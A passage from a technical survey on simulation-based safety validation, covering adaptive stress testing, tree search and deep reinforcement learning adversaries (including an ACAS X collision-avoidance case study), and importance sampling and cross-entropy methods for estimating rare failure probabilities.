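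In the drift example, a good policy is to divide the remaining distance by the number of gusts left. From position 0, this gives sixteen gusts of 1, the most likely failure. If the vehicle starts at 4, the same rule gives gusts of 0.75 and again ends at 16, whereas a stored sequence of sixteen 1s would overshoot to 20. If each step also adds hidden noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a stored sequence needs a target of 17.2 to cause a failure with 99.9% probability, because the noise from all sixteen steps adds up. The policy corrects each error at the next step, so only the last step's error remains and a target of 16.3 is enough.

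### Disturbances as actions

Reinforcement learning treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, a model of making decisions in sequence. At each step the process is in a state $s$, the learner chooses an action, the process moves to a new state $s'$ and the learner receives a reward. In safety validation the action is the disturbance $x$. The new state follows a probability distribution $P(s' \mid s, x)$, which covers the environment, the system under test and any random numbers that the simulator itself draws. The learner only has to run the simulator and observe the result, so it doesn't need a formula for $P$ and the system can remain a black box.

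"Markov" means that the state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. In the drift example, time and position are enough. For a real controller, the state must also include the controller's internal memory, which the simulator may not expose.

The learner tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Many algorithms estimate a function $Q(s, x)$, the expected return after disturbance $x$ in state $s$ if every later choice is the best possible. With an exact $Q$, the best policy is to pick the disturbance with the highest value at each step.

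### A reward for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses this framework to look for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

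where $R_E$ is a constant of zero or more, $d$ is the miss distance, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the disturbance model for a single step. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so the return of a failing run is the log-likelihood of its disturbances plus $R_E$. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, since any discount would make an improbable disturbance cheaper late in the run than early on.

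With constants dropped, each gust in the drift example contributes $-x_t^2/2$. Sixteen gusts of 1 therefore score −8 and a single gust of 16 scores −128, so the learner prefers the steady wind. (Corso and colleagues print the AST formula as a cost to minimise, but leave the log-likelihood with the sign it has in the reward. Minimising that cost would favour the least likely disturbances.)

The constant $R_E$ keeps the learner from preferring a likely run that passes to a less likely failure. Suppose the tester measures the miss distance in units of two, so that a vehicle at 8 has a miss distance of 4. Sixteen gusts of 0.5 then score −2 for likelihood and −4 for the miss. Without $R_E$, this passing run's total of −6 is higher than the steady wind's −8. Any $R_E$ above 2 gives the steady wind the higher score. The penalty weight $\lambda$ in an ordinary cost function has the same problem and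 is harder to set, because it also changes which failure scores best. $R_E$ is the same for every failure, so the tester can make it large without changing how failures rank.

It also means that a graze and a head-on collision earn the same reward. Once the learner has found a failure, it works only on making that failure more likely. Until then, it has only the miss distance to guide it. Lee and colleagues allow a large fixed penalty where no such distance exists, but they expect a good distance measure to speed up the search greatly.

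### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of disturbances and spends most of its runs on the branches that have given the best returns. Each run has four steps:

1. *Selection*: start at the root and choose among the disturbances already tried at each node, until the run reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion*: add a node for a new disturbance.
3. *Rollout*: finish the run with disturbances from a simple rule, such as random draws.
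4. *Backpropagation*: use the return of the run to update the estimates at every node it passed through.

Selection has to balance good branches against neglected ones. The usual rule picks the disturbance with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is now the average return so far, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node, $N(s,x)$ counts the times the search chose $x$ there, and the tester sets $c$. Take a node with ten visits, seven to a gust with an average return of −20 and three to a gust with an average of −24. At $c = 1$ the totals are −19.4 and −23.1, so the search repeats the better gust. At $c = 20$ they are −8.5 and −6.5, and it goes back to the neglected one.

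The standard algorithm works best with a short list of possible actions and a state it can read. Lee and colleagues had neither, because the aircraft system they tested came as compiled software with a hidden internal state. Their version chooses *random seeds* instead of disturbances. A seed sets the starting point of a random number generator, so the same seed in the same state always makes the simulator draw the same disturbance. The simulator only has to reset, take a step with a given seed, and report the density of the disturbance, the miss distance, and whether the run has failed or ended. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests this arrangement for organisations that don't want to expose how their system works.

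Each node then stores the list of seeds that led to it, and replaying the list returns the simulator to the same state. Corso and colleagues report that testers commonly store only past disturbances, even when they can see the state, because a continuous state rarely repeats. Replay works only if every random number in the simulator comes from the seeded generator. The tree search therefore handles a random simulator by controlling its randomness, whereas a policy that observes the state can react to random outcomes.

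There are far too many seeds to try each one at every node. If every visit drew a new seed, the tree would never grow beyond its first level. *Progressive widening* allows a new seed only while the number already tried at the node is below $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits. With Lee and colleagues' values of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node has about 4 seeds after 10 visits and about 320 after 2,000. The remaining visits go to seeds already tried there, which makes those seeds' averages more reliable and deepens the tree.

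Neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so a search over seeds can't slightly weaken a good gust. It can only draw a new one from the disturbance model. In the drift example, the strongest of 320 first gusts would typically be a little under 3, which rules out the single gust of 16 but also any failure that needs one very rare disturbance. According to the survey, Delmas and colleagues avoided seeds by choosing a few representative disturbances in advance.

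Lee and colleagues also changed the algorithm to save the best seed sequence separately, because the best run often comes from a rollout, whose random second half the tree doesn't record. Unlike rapidly-exploring random trees, the search doesn't require the tester to choose a measure of distance between states, which is difficult. However, it starts every run from the beginning, so it has to simulate the early steps again each time.

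Zhang and colleagues combined tree search with an optimiser in 2018. In Corso and colleagues' account, each node represents a region of the disturbance space at one time step, for example "the first gust is between 1 and 2". The algorithm estimates a node's value by running an optimiser over whole disturbance sequences whose first steps must stay within the regions on the branch leading to that node. The tree search therefore explores different regions, while the optimiser refines the disturbances within them. An optimiser can also choose which untried region to add next.

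The benefit depended on the optimiser. CMA-ES already explores on its own, so it gained less than simulated annealing. Globalised Nelder–Mead, a local search that explores only by restarting at random, improved significantly. Each new node now requires a whole optimisation, so the tester has to divide the budget between a larger tree and better estimates, a balance that Zhang and colleagues found critical.

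### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Large airliners carry a computer that monitors nearby traffic and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. When Lee and colleagues began their study, the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing a new system, ACAS X, to replace the existing one, TCAS. Lee and colleagues joined the validation team and tested prototypes, using tree search as the learning algorithm.

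A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each search began from fixed positions and speeds. In searches with two aircraft, these came from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. With three, the simulator placed the aircraft on a circle, heading for the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds.

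The disturbances were changes in the pilots' airspeed, vertical speed and rate of turn, again with probabilities from the traffic model. Pilots followed all advice perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. While they followed it, the search could still change their airspeed and turns. The sensors had no noise. The miss distance was the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, which only roughly fits this two-part rule.

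| Search | Starting situations | Runs per situation | Near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | in 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | in 25 situations |
| ACAS X against TCAS | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 runs, from 10 situations |
| TCAS against ACAS X | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 runs, from 22 situations |

Several of the two-aircraft failures came from unlucky timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before the pilot responded. The pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a later reversal of the advice could not prevent the near-collision, 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures involved tight turns, pilots who first manoeuvred against the advice, or a sudden climb or dive towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass. Most of the failures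 had more than one cause.

Lee and colleagues consider such behaviour very unlikely in practice. They expect the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than the traffic model implies, because real pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator omits. Whether the most likely failure under a disturbance model is realistic therefore depends on how accurate the model is.

The three-aircraft search exposed a real design flaw that nobody had built into the test. The aircraft agree in pairs on who climbs and who descends. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level and lets the others go round it. In some of the failures, all three received conflicting messages, so they held the same vertical speed and kept closing on each other. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and, like the TCAS team, were working on it.

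The search found no failure in the other 82 two-aircraft situations, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was possible from those starting conditions.

#### Comparing two systems

The last two rows of the table come from *differential adaptive stress testing*, which searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. It runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds. The learner receives $R_E$ if the first system fails and loses $R_E$ if the second fails. The reward also decreases with the miss distance in the first simulator, increases with the miss distance in the second, and includes the log-likelihoods of both runs. The same seeds produce the same manoeuvres until the two systems give different advice. The states then diverge and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres, so the systems are no longer compared under exactly the same conditions.

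ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but explained some of its failures, because it leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one of the TCAS failures, the first advice came just as the two aircraft crossed in altitude. TCAS then reversed the advice, but the pilots responded late, so the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided on the third crossing.

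Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures than ACAS X, in line with earlier simulation studies. But the counts are a poor measure of relative risk, because the search kept the ten best runs from each start and several failures may be variants of one encounter. Random simulations give a better measure. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% across 75 million simulated encounters, and the reduction was 54% in a smaller set of 100,000. The differential search is useful for showing how the safer system can still do worse.

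#### Tree search against random search

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo on 100 two-aircraft encounters, using the same laptop and equal computing time. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while Monte Carlo found none at any time limit they tried. This is strong evidence that the rewards guided the search. However, the study doesn't include an optimiser that uses the same miss distance, which would have been a stronger baseline.

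The results were part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS.

### Training a neural network

Tree search has to be rerun for every new starting situation. A neural network can generalise from one state to similar states, so one trained adversary may work for many starting situations. *Deep reinforcement learning* uses such networks to represent the values, the policy, or both.

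A *deep Q-network* (DQN) takes the state as input and outputs an estimate of $Q$ for each possible disturbance. During training, the algorithm picks the disturbance with the highest estimate most of the time, and a random one with a small probability $\epsilon$. After each step it moves the estimate towards

$$R(s,x) + \gamma \max_{x'} Q(s', x').$$

In the drift example, with $R_E = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, a gust of 1 takes the vehicle from position 14 to 15 with one gust left, for a reward of −0.5. If the network's estimate for the best last gust is −0.5, the target is −1, and training would raise a previous estimate of −3 towards it. The algorithm can keep old steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, so it needs fewer simulations. However, a DQN needs a separate output for each possible disturbance. Five gust strengths need only five outputs, but ten cars with five possible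 accelerations each need almost ten million.

*Policy-gradient methods* handle continuous disturbances. For example, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the algorithm draws the next disturbance from it. Training then makes a disturbance more probable if it led to a higher return than the policy usually achieves from that state. The difference between these returns is the *advantage*, $A(s,x)$. Advantage estimates vary widely from run to run, and one bad update can ruin the policy. *Trust region policy optimisation*, which several driving studies used, therefore limits how much each update can change the policy.

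*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) gets a similar effect more simply. Let $r$ be the probability of a disturbance under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\; \operatorname{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the given range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ now sets how far that range extends on either side of 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a disturbance with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable, so the update has no reason to go further.

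*Actor-critic* methods train two networks. The actor picks the disturbance, and the critic estimates the return, which is used in training the actor to judge which choices were better than expected. Some of these methods, such as *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), use continuous disturbances and a replay buffer.

#### Policies without the simulator's state

All of these networks need the simulator's state after every disturbance, which can be difficult to obtain from a large commercial simulator. In 2019, Koren and Kochenderfer devised a policy that doesn't need these observations. Corso and colleagues describe it as a *recurrent* network, which carries memory between steps. Its inputs are the initial state and the previous disturbance, so it can adapt to different starting conditions.

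In the drift example, the starting position and the past gusts are enough to determine the vehicle's position, which is their sum. If the simulator adds hidden noise, however, they are no longer enough. A policy that never observes the simulator cannot correct for this noise, and the ability to do so is one of the main reasons to train a policy.

#### Go-Explore

If no miss distance is available and failures need a long chain of events, random exploration may never reach a failure, leaving the policy with no reward to learn from. *Go-Explore* addresses this in two phases. The first explores with a tree search until it finds promising runs. The second, called robustification, uses deep reinforcement learning to turn them into a policy. The original version relied on the simulator's state in both phases. In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer changed it to use the history of disturbances instead,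 so its simulator requirements are close to those of the seed-based tree search.

### Two ships against one

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used several adversaries with recurrent policies to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. They ran the tests in a *co-simulation*, which joins separate models of the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts. Each model is a sealed file with defined inputs and outputs, so suppliers can contribute one without revealing how it works. The adversaries therefore observe only part of the state, and their recurrent networks estimate the rest from past observations.

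The scenario has three ships: the *own ship*, which carries the collision-avoidance system under test, and two others controlled by the adversary. In earlier maritime studies, the adversary set a ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals. Sitorus and colleagues object that this produces jerky, unrealistic courses in which the ship keeps turning towards the own ship. Their adversary sets *waypoints* instead. An ordinary autopilot steers each ship to its waypoint, and the adversary chooses a new waypoint only when the ship gets close to the current one. Each new waypoint must bring the ship nearer to its destination.

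Choosing waypoints also shortens the problem for the learner, because one decision may cover many steps of the simulation, much as control points reduce the number of inputs for an optimiser. The adversary chooses how long a stretch of the route each waypoint affects, so it can make small corrections or large detours. The two ships can reach their waypoints at different times, in which case the algorithm ignores the policy's output for the ship that isn't due for a decision.

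Sitorus and colleagues trained the policy with a recurrent version of PPO on head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. The reward encourages interception and discourages abrupt changes of course. A run counts as a success for the adversary if the own ship collides with another ship or stays too far from its planned route for too long. If the two adversary ships hit each other, the run counts as a failure of the search.

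An earlier version with one adversary ship had produced only near-collisions. Sitorus and colleagues report that the policy for two adversary ships works across different encounters, can improve with further training, and remains effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. They say they rejected tree search because they needed a reusable policy, which it could not provide.

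The system under test has a known weakness. It gives each threatening ship a risk score based on the time and distance to the closest approach and on how fast the gap is closing, then responds only to the ship with the highest score. The response is always half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard, so placing a second ship in the path of that turn is an obvious way to defeat the system. The experiment tests whether an adversary can learn to exploit such a weakness from many starting positions, which is easier than finding a weakness that the testers don't know about.

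### Rewarding the steps that cause a violation

Adaptive stress testing (AST) rewards likely disturbances at every step but gives information about failure only at the end. In a long simulation, the learner must therefore work out which of many disturbances affected the outcome. Computing robustness on the partial trajectory doesn't help much, because its upper bound often stays constant.

CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 ARCH-COMP falsification competition, replaces this signal with *causation monitoring*. According to Khandait and colleagues, the learner chooses an input at each step, the simulator produces the next part of the run, and the reward is a monitor's measure of how much the system's current behaviour contributes to violating the requirement. CRLFal uses no disturbance model, so it looks for any counterexample, however unlikely, and its reward contains no likelihood that the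 discount factor of 0.99 could distort.

The learner is DDPG. The actor network has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. The critic processes the state and the input in separate branches of 128 units, then combines them in layers of 256 and 128. Training uses batches of 64 steps from a replay buffer that holds 10,000 steps. Each search is limited to 100 simulations, compared with up to 1,500 for some other entrants.

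One hundred simulations provide very little training. On the chain-of-cars benchmark, where each input consists of 20 segments, they yield 2,000 steps if the learner makes one choice per segment. Those steps would fill a fifth of the buffer, while the connections between the actor's hidden layers alone have about 41,000 weights. So few steps are unlikely to produce a well-trained policy, but the search stops at the first counterexample, so it needs only one lucky or well-guided run. In this setting, reinforcement learning acts more like an optimiser that receives feedback during the run.

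### Cost, stability and variety

Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many simulations. The ACAS X study's 2,000 runs for each of 100 starts total 200,000 runs, which would take one computer 139 days at a minute each. Replay buffers and step-by-step rewards reduce the number of simulations that deep methods need, and *dense reinforcement learning* reduces it further by training only on the moments that matter for safety. A tester can also make up for the simulations used in training by reusing the policy in many tests. The maritime policy, for example, works from many starts and against a second version of the system. Reuse doesn't help a tester who wants one counterexample from one start. A reused policy may also keep targeting the old version's weaknesses and miss those introduced in the new one.

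Training can also be brittle, another problem raised in the survey. Trust regions and clipping limit the damage from a bad update. Brittleness also matters less to testers than to robot designers, because testers need failures more than they need a good policy. If the algorithm saves a failing run, that run remains a valid counterexample even if the policy later gets worse. Brittle training does more harm in the search for the most likely failure, where a poor policy may return an improbable one with no sign that a more likely one exists. Tree search with progressive widening converges to the best run as the number of iterations grows without limit, but that theorem doesn't establish how close the search gets in 2,000 iterations.

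A learner may also find the same failure repeatedly. The AST reward encourages this because it has a single best answer and gives no extra reward for finding a second kind of failure. In a drift problem where the vehicle also fails at −16, a steady wind from either side would be equally likely, but once a policy had learned to push right, the reward would not encourage it to try left. Lee and colleagues got some variety by searching from many starts and keeping the ten best runs from each. PPO can include an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for remaining random so that it settles on one approach later. However, randomness around a failure mostly produces close copies of it, so some researchers change the reward to favour failures that differ from earlier ones or that the system could have avoided.

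## Importance sampling with a fitted proposal

Even a varied collection of failures doesn't show how often a system fails. Any driverless car can crash if the drivers around it behave badly enough, so a thorough search will find crashes for even the best car. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) therefore consider it unreasonable to demand safety in every scenario, and instead estimate the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic.

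The acceptable probability of a failure depends on how bad the failure would be. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that decides one crash caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company should release the car only if it causes fewer than one crash per 100 million miles.

### Weighting the runs

To correct for drawing runs from a *proposal distribution* $q(\mathbf{x})$ instead of the disturbance model $p(\mathbf{x})$, importance sampling counts each failure in proportion to its *importance weight*, $w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$:

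$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}_i)\notin\psi\}.$$

If the proposal makes a failure a thousand times more common than it really is, that failure counts as a thousandth of one. The $q$ in the weight cancels the $q$ from which the runs come, so the estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every possible failure. Its variance is

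$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x})\notin\psi\}\big] - P_{\text{fail}}^2\Big).$$

The variance is large when a few failures have much greater weights than the rest, and zero when all runs fail and have the same weight. The ideal proposal is therefore the disturbance model restricted to failures:

$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x})\notin\psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

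Every weight would then equal $P_{\text{fail}}$, and a single run would give the exact answer. But as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, this proposal contains $P_{\text{fail}}$, which the tester is trying to find. It also requires knowing in advance which sequences fail. Practical methods therefore fit an approximation.

In the drift example, a simple approximation is to shift the mean of every gust from 0 to 1 and leave the standard deviation at 1. The final position $S$ then has a mean of 16, so half the runs fail. The weight works out as $e^{8-S}$. A run that ends at 16 counts as about one 3,000th of a failure, and one that ends at 20 as one 163,000th. The average of the squared weights over all runs, with passing runs counted as zero, is

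$$e^{16}\,\big(1-\Phi(8)\big) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9},$$

or 5.5 times the square of the failure probability. Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.5 per run, so an error of 10% takes about 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

The tester can also reuse these runs if the disturbance model changes. Suppose new data show that gusts have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. Only $p$ in the weights changes, so the tester can recalculate them without running the simulator again. The 450 runs then estimate the new failure probability, 1.4 in 10,000, with an error of about 11%.

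### When the proposal misses a way to fail

Now suppose that the vehicle also fails if it ends at −16 or below. The true failure probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. With every gust's mean still at 1, the final position has to fall eight standard deviations below its average to reach −16, which has a probability of about 6 in $10^{16}$. In practice the tester sees only failures on the right, so the estimate stays at about 3.2 in 100,000. Its apparent standard error is 10%, but the true value is ten standard errors higher.

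The estimator is still correct on average, but only because of runs that never happen in practice. A failure on the left would have a weight of at least $e^{24}$, or 26 billion. These weights make the true variance enormous, but the tester estimates the variance from the observed runs, none of which has such a weight.

A *mixture* fixes this. The tester draws half the runs with a mean gust of 1 and half with a mean gust of −1, and uses the average of the two densities as $q$ in every weight. Both kinds of failure are now common, and reaching an error of 10% again takes about 450 runs. If the vehicle could fail only on the right, half the runs would be largely wasted, and the same precision would take about 1,000 runs. Those extra runs are a small addition for protection against missing failures on the left, but the tester has to know that such failures are worth looking for. Counterexamples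 from the other three families can help, since each distinct kind of failure can become the centre of one part of the mixture.

#### Checking the weights

A common check on a proposal is the *effective sample size*,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of runs if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. When the tester includes the weights of all runs, this check condemns the good proposal. A batch of 450 runs from the one-sided drift example typically has an effective sample size of only three or four. The largest weights belong to runs with little wind, which are ordinary under the disturbance model but rare under the proposal. However, those runs pass, so they add nothing to the estimate. When the tester includes only the weights of the failures, the effective sample size is about 82, which correctly indicates an error of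 around 10%.

This difference also matters for *self-normalised* importance sampling, a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This variant is useful when the tester knows $p$ or $q$ only up to a constant, but it needs a proposal that also covers ordinary passing runs. In the drift example, 450 weights typically add up to about a quarter of the expected total, so the variant would overestimate the failure probability about fourfold.

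Computing the effective sample size from failures alone doesn't reveal a missed failure mode. When failures occur on both sides but the proposal reaches only one side, the effective sample size is still about 82. No statistic based only on the observed failures can show that another kind is missing.

#### Limiting the damage

One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the disturbance model itself. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so the method never needs more than ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Bounded weights also allow error limits that hold for a finite number of runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich and Krasowski, 2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with such guarantees. But the safeguard doesn't make a small batch reliable. Of 450 runs in the two-sided drift example, 45 would come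 from the disturbance model, and the chance that any of them failed on the left would be about one in 700.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside importance sampling. If plain Monte Carlo finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate; otherwise, the tester uses the importance-sampling estimate. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo alone, but it does not limit the error. With 450 runs of each kind in the two-sided example, plain Monte Carlo would find no failures 97% of the time, and the tester would then use the importance-sampling estimate, which is half the true value.

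*Weight clipping*, which replaces every weight above a limit with the limit, makes estimates more stable by reducing the influence of the failures that the proposal underrepresents, so the estimates can be too low. In the two-sided example with 10% of runs from the disturbance model, failures on the left have a weight of 10. Clipping at 1 would remove nine-tenths of their contribution, and even with unlimited runs the estimate would settle at 3.5 in 100,000 instead of 6.3, making the system look safer than it is.

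### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* finds a proposal by trial. The tester picks a family of distributions $q(\mathbf{x};\theta)$, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and the algorithm looks for the parameters $\theta$ that bring it closest to the ideal proposal. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as adaptive importance sampling that measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. In practice, minimising this divergence means fitting the family to the failing runs by weighted maximum likelihood:

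$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i \text{ fails}\}\; w(\mathbf{x}_i)\, \log q(\mathbf{x}_i;\theta).$$

For a normal distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of the failures. The importance weights, which CMA-ES doesn't use, keep the fit centred on likely failures.

At the start there may be no failures to average, so the algorithm treats the fraction $\rho$ of runs with the lowest cost as if they had failed. Corso and colleagues give 1% to 20% as the usual range for $\rho$. As the proposal moves towards failure, the cost threshold falls until it reaches the one that defines a real failure.

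For the drift example, suppose that $\rho$ is 10% and each round has 1,000 runs. Leaving random errors aside, the search takes three rounds:

| Round | Mean gust at the start | Final position needed to count | New mean gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 12.2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 16 | 1.06 |

After 3,000 runs the proposal is as good as the one above, and another 450 runs give the estimate. The same family of distributions doesn't work when the vehicle can fail on both sides, because the best runs then lie on both the left and the right. Their average is close to no wind, so the proposal hardly moves. The tester needs a mixture with at least one component for each kind of failure, but usually doesn't know how many kinds there are.

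In 2016, Kim and Kochenderfer used the cross-entropy method to estimate the failure probability of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to Corso and colleagues, this study, like most of its kind, used distributions for which the maximum has an exact formula.

#### A driving system tested as a whole

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to much larger problems. They simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with the system under test controlling one of them. The proposal covered about 500 inputs, including the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 weights of a neural network that imitated human drivers. The network was trained on recordings of traffic on that road. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold.

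They tested two driving systems, one using lidar (a laser sensor) and a slower one that also used camera images. For the second system, they fitted the proposal in 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, then compared 50,000 runs sampled from it with 50,000 sampled from the disturbance model. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy proposal |
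|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| 0.23 s | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| 0.25 s | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

The fitted proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo, but the gain in precision was much smaller. At the strictest threshold, the cross-entropy method's error was 31% of its estimate, while plain Monte Carlo's would have been about 34% if it had also been given the 20,000 runs used for fitting.

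The cross-entropy estimates are also lower at all four thresholds. For the lidar system, they are lower than those from 1.3 million plain runs at three of the four thresholds. A proposal that partly misses some kinds of failure would produce this pattern. Chance might also produce it, because the errors are large and the comparisons are not independent, since each threshold's dangerous runs include those of the stricter ones.

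The comparison for the lidar system is less favourable once it includes the runs used for fitting. O'Kelly and colleagues used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to fit that proposal and 100,000 more to make the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller standard error at every threshold they reported. They deliberately kept the proposal close to the disturbance model, partly to avoid numerical problems with the weights and partly to keep the simulated drivers behaving like people. This limited how much the method could improve on plain Monte Carlo.

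The proposal was still useful for finding failures. It had learned to box in the car under test and make the vehicles behind it 20% faster. Engineers could rank the resulting dangerous runs by how likely they were in ordinary traffic.

### Learning which runs will fail

A tester can build a proposal from a classifier that predicts which disturbance sequences lead to failure. In the version by Huang and colleagues (2018), which Corso and colleagues describe, the algorithm first simulates a sample of sequences and fits a *support vector machine*, which draws a boundary between those that passed and those that failed. It then finds the failure with the highest density under the current proposal and moves the proposal's centre there.

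In the drift example, if the proposal starts as the disturbance model, that point is the most likely failure, the steady wind of strength 1. The method therefore arrives at the proposal that needs 450 runs. This works well if the failures form a *convex* set, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Failures on both sides do not form a convex set, because a run halfway between a strong left wind and an equally strong right wind is calm and passes.

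Huang and colleagues therefore use a mixture of normal distributions and centre each one separately. They also fit the boundary in a space with extra dimensions, where a straight boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original space. But training the classifier to predict where failures lie requires several examples of failures. Collecting these examples becomes impractical with many inputs if the first sample has to cover the whole space evenly.

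#### Failures of weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues made up for the shortage of failures by learning from earlier versions of the system. They studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, which fail often at first and rarely by the end. They used runs already produced during training to fit a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

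Their proposal changes only the starting conditions $x$. The rest of the run is random, so the same start sometimes fails and sometimes passes. Let $f(x)$ be the chance of failure from $x$. It seems natural to choose starts in proportion to $f(x)\,p(x)$, but if every start has some chance of failure, this has exactly the same variance as plain Monte Carlo. It chooses safer starts so rarely that their few failures have very large weights. The variance is smallest for

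$$q^*(x) \propto \sqrt{f(x)}\;p(x).$$

Suppose two starts are equally common in practice, and one fails 4% of the time and the other 0.01%. The square-root rule samples the riskier start 20 times as often as the other, although it fails 400 times as often. In a simulator without uncontrolled randomness, $f$ is either 0 or 1, so it equals its square root and the ideal proposal is the same as before. Cao and Choe note that the ideal proposal for deterministic simulators dates from the 1950s, while the one for random simulators is recent.

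To apply the rule, the algorithm draws a start from the natural distribution and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the network's prediction for $f$. It repeats this until it accepts a start, and only then runs the simulator. The proposal depends only on the relative predictions, so if an earlier agent fails a thousand times as often as the final agent from every start, a network trained on the earlier agent's failures gives the same proposal as one trained on the final agent's.

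They tested this on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The first two rows of the table give the median over five agents in each setting. For the last two rows, the aim was to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, plain Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 110,000 |
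| Runs to find a failure, with predictions | 5 | 33 |
| Runs for the estimate, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs for the estimate, with predictions | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictions reduced the simulation needed to find a failure by a factor of over 3,000, but reduced the simulation needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only 34. A search needs just one failure, so it can concentrate on the most dangerous starting conditions. An estimate also has to include the less dangerous ones, because there may be many more of them.

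Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against independent plain Monte Carlo runs, 5 million on the racing car and 20 million on the humanoid. This comparison is good evidence that the proposal did not miss a large share of the failures. A tester who needs importance sampling because plain Monte Carlo would take too many runs won't have this check.

The method depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the final version's failures. Retraining can remove old weaknesses and leave others. One humanoid agent no longer failed from any of the starts that had caused failures in training, but it did fail from others. The network can generalise beyond individual starts, and Uesato and colleagues designed the humanoid's network to predict a higher risk of failure for starts unlike any in its training data. Neither feature helps if the final agent fails in an entirely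 new way from starts that resemble those in the data.

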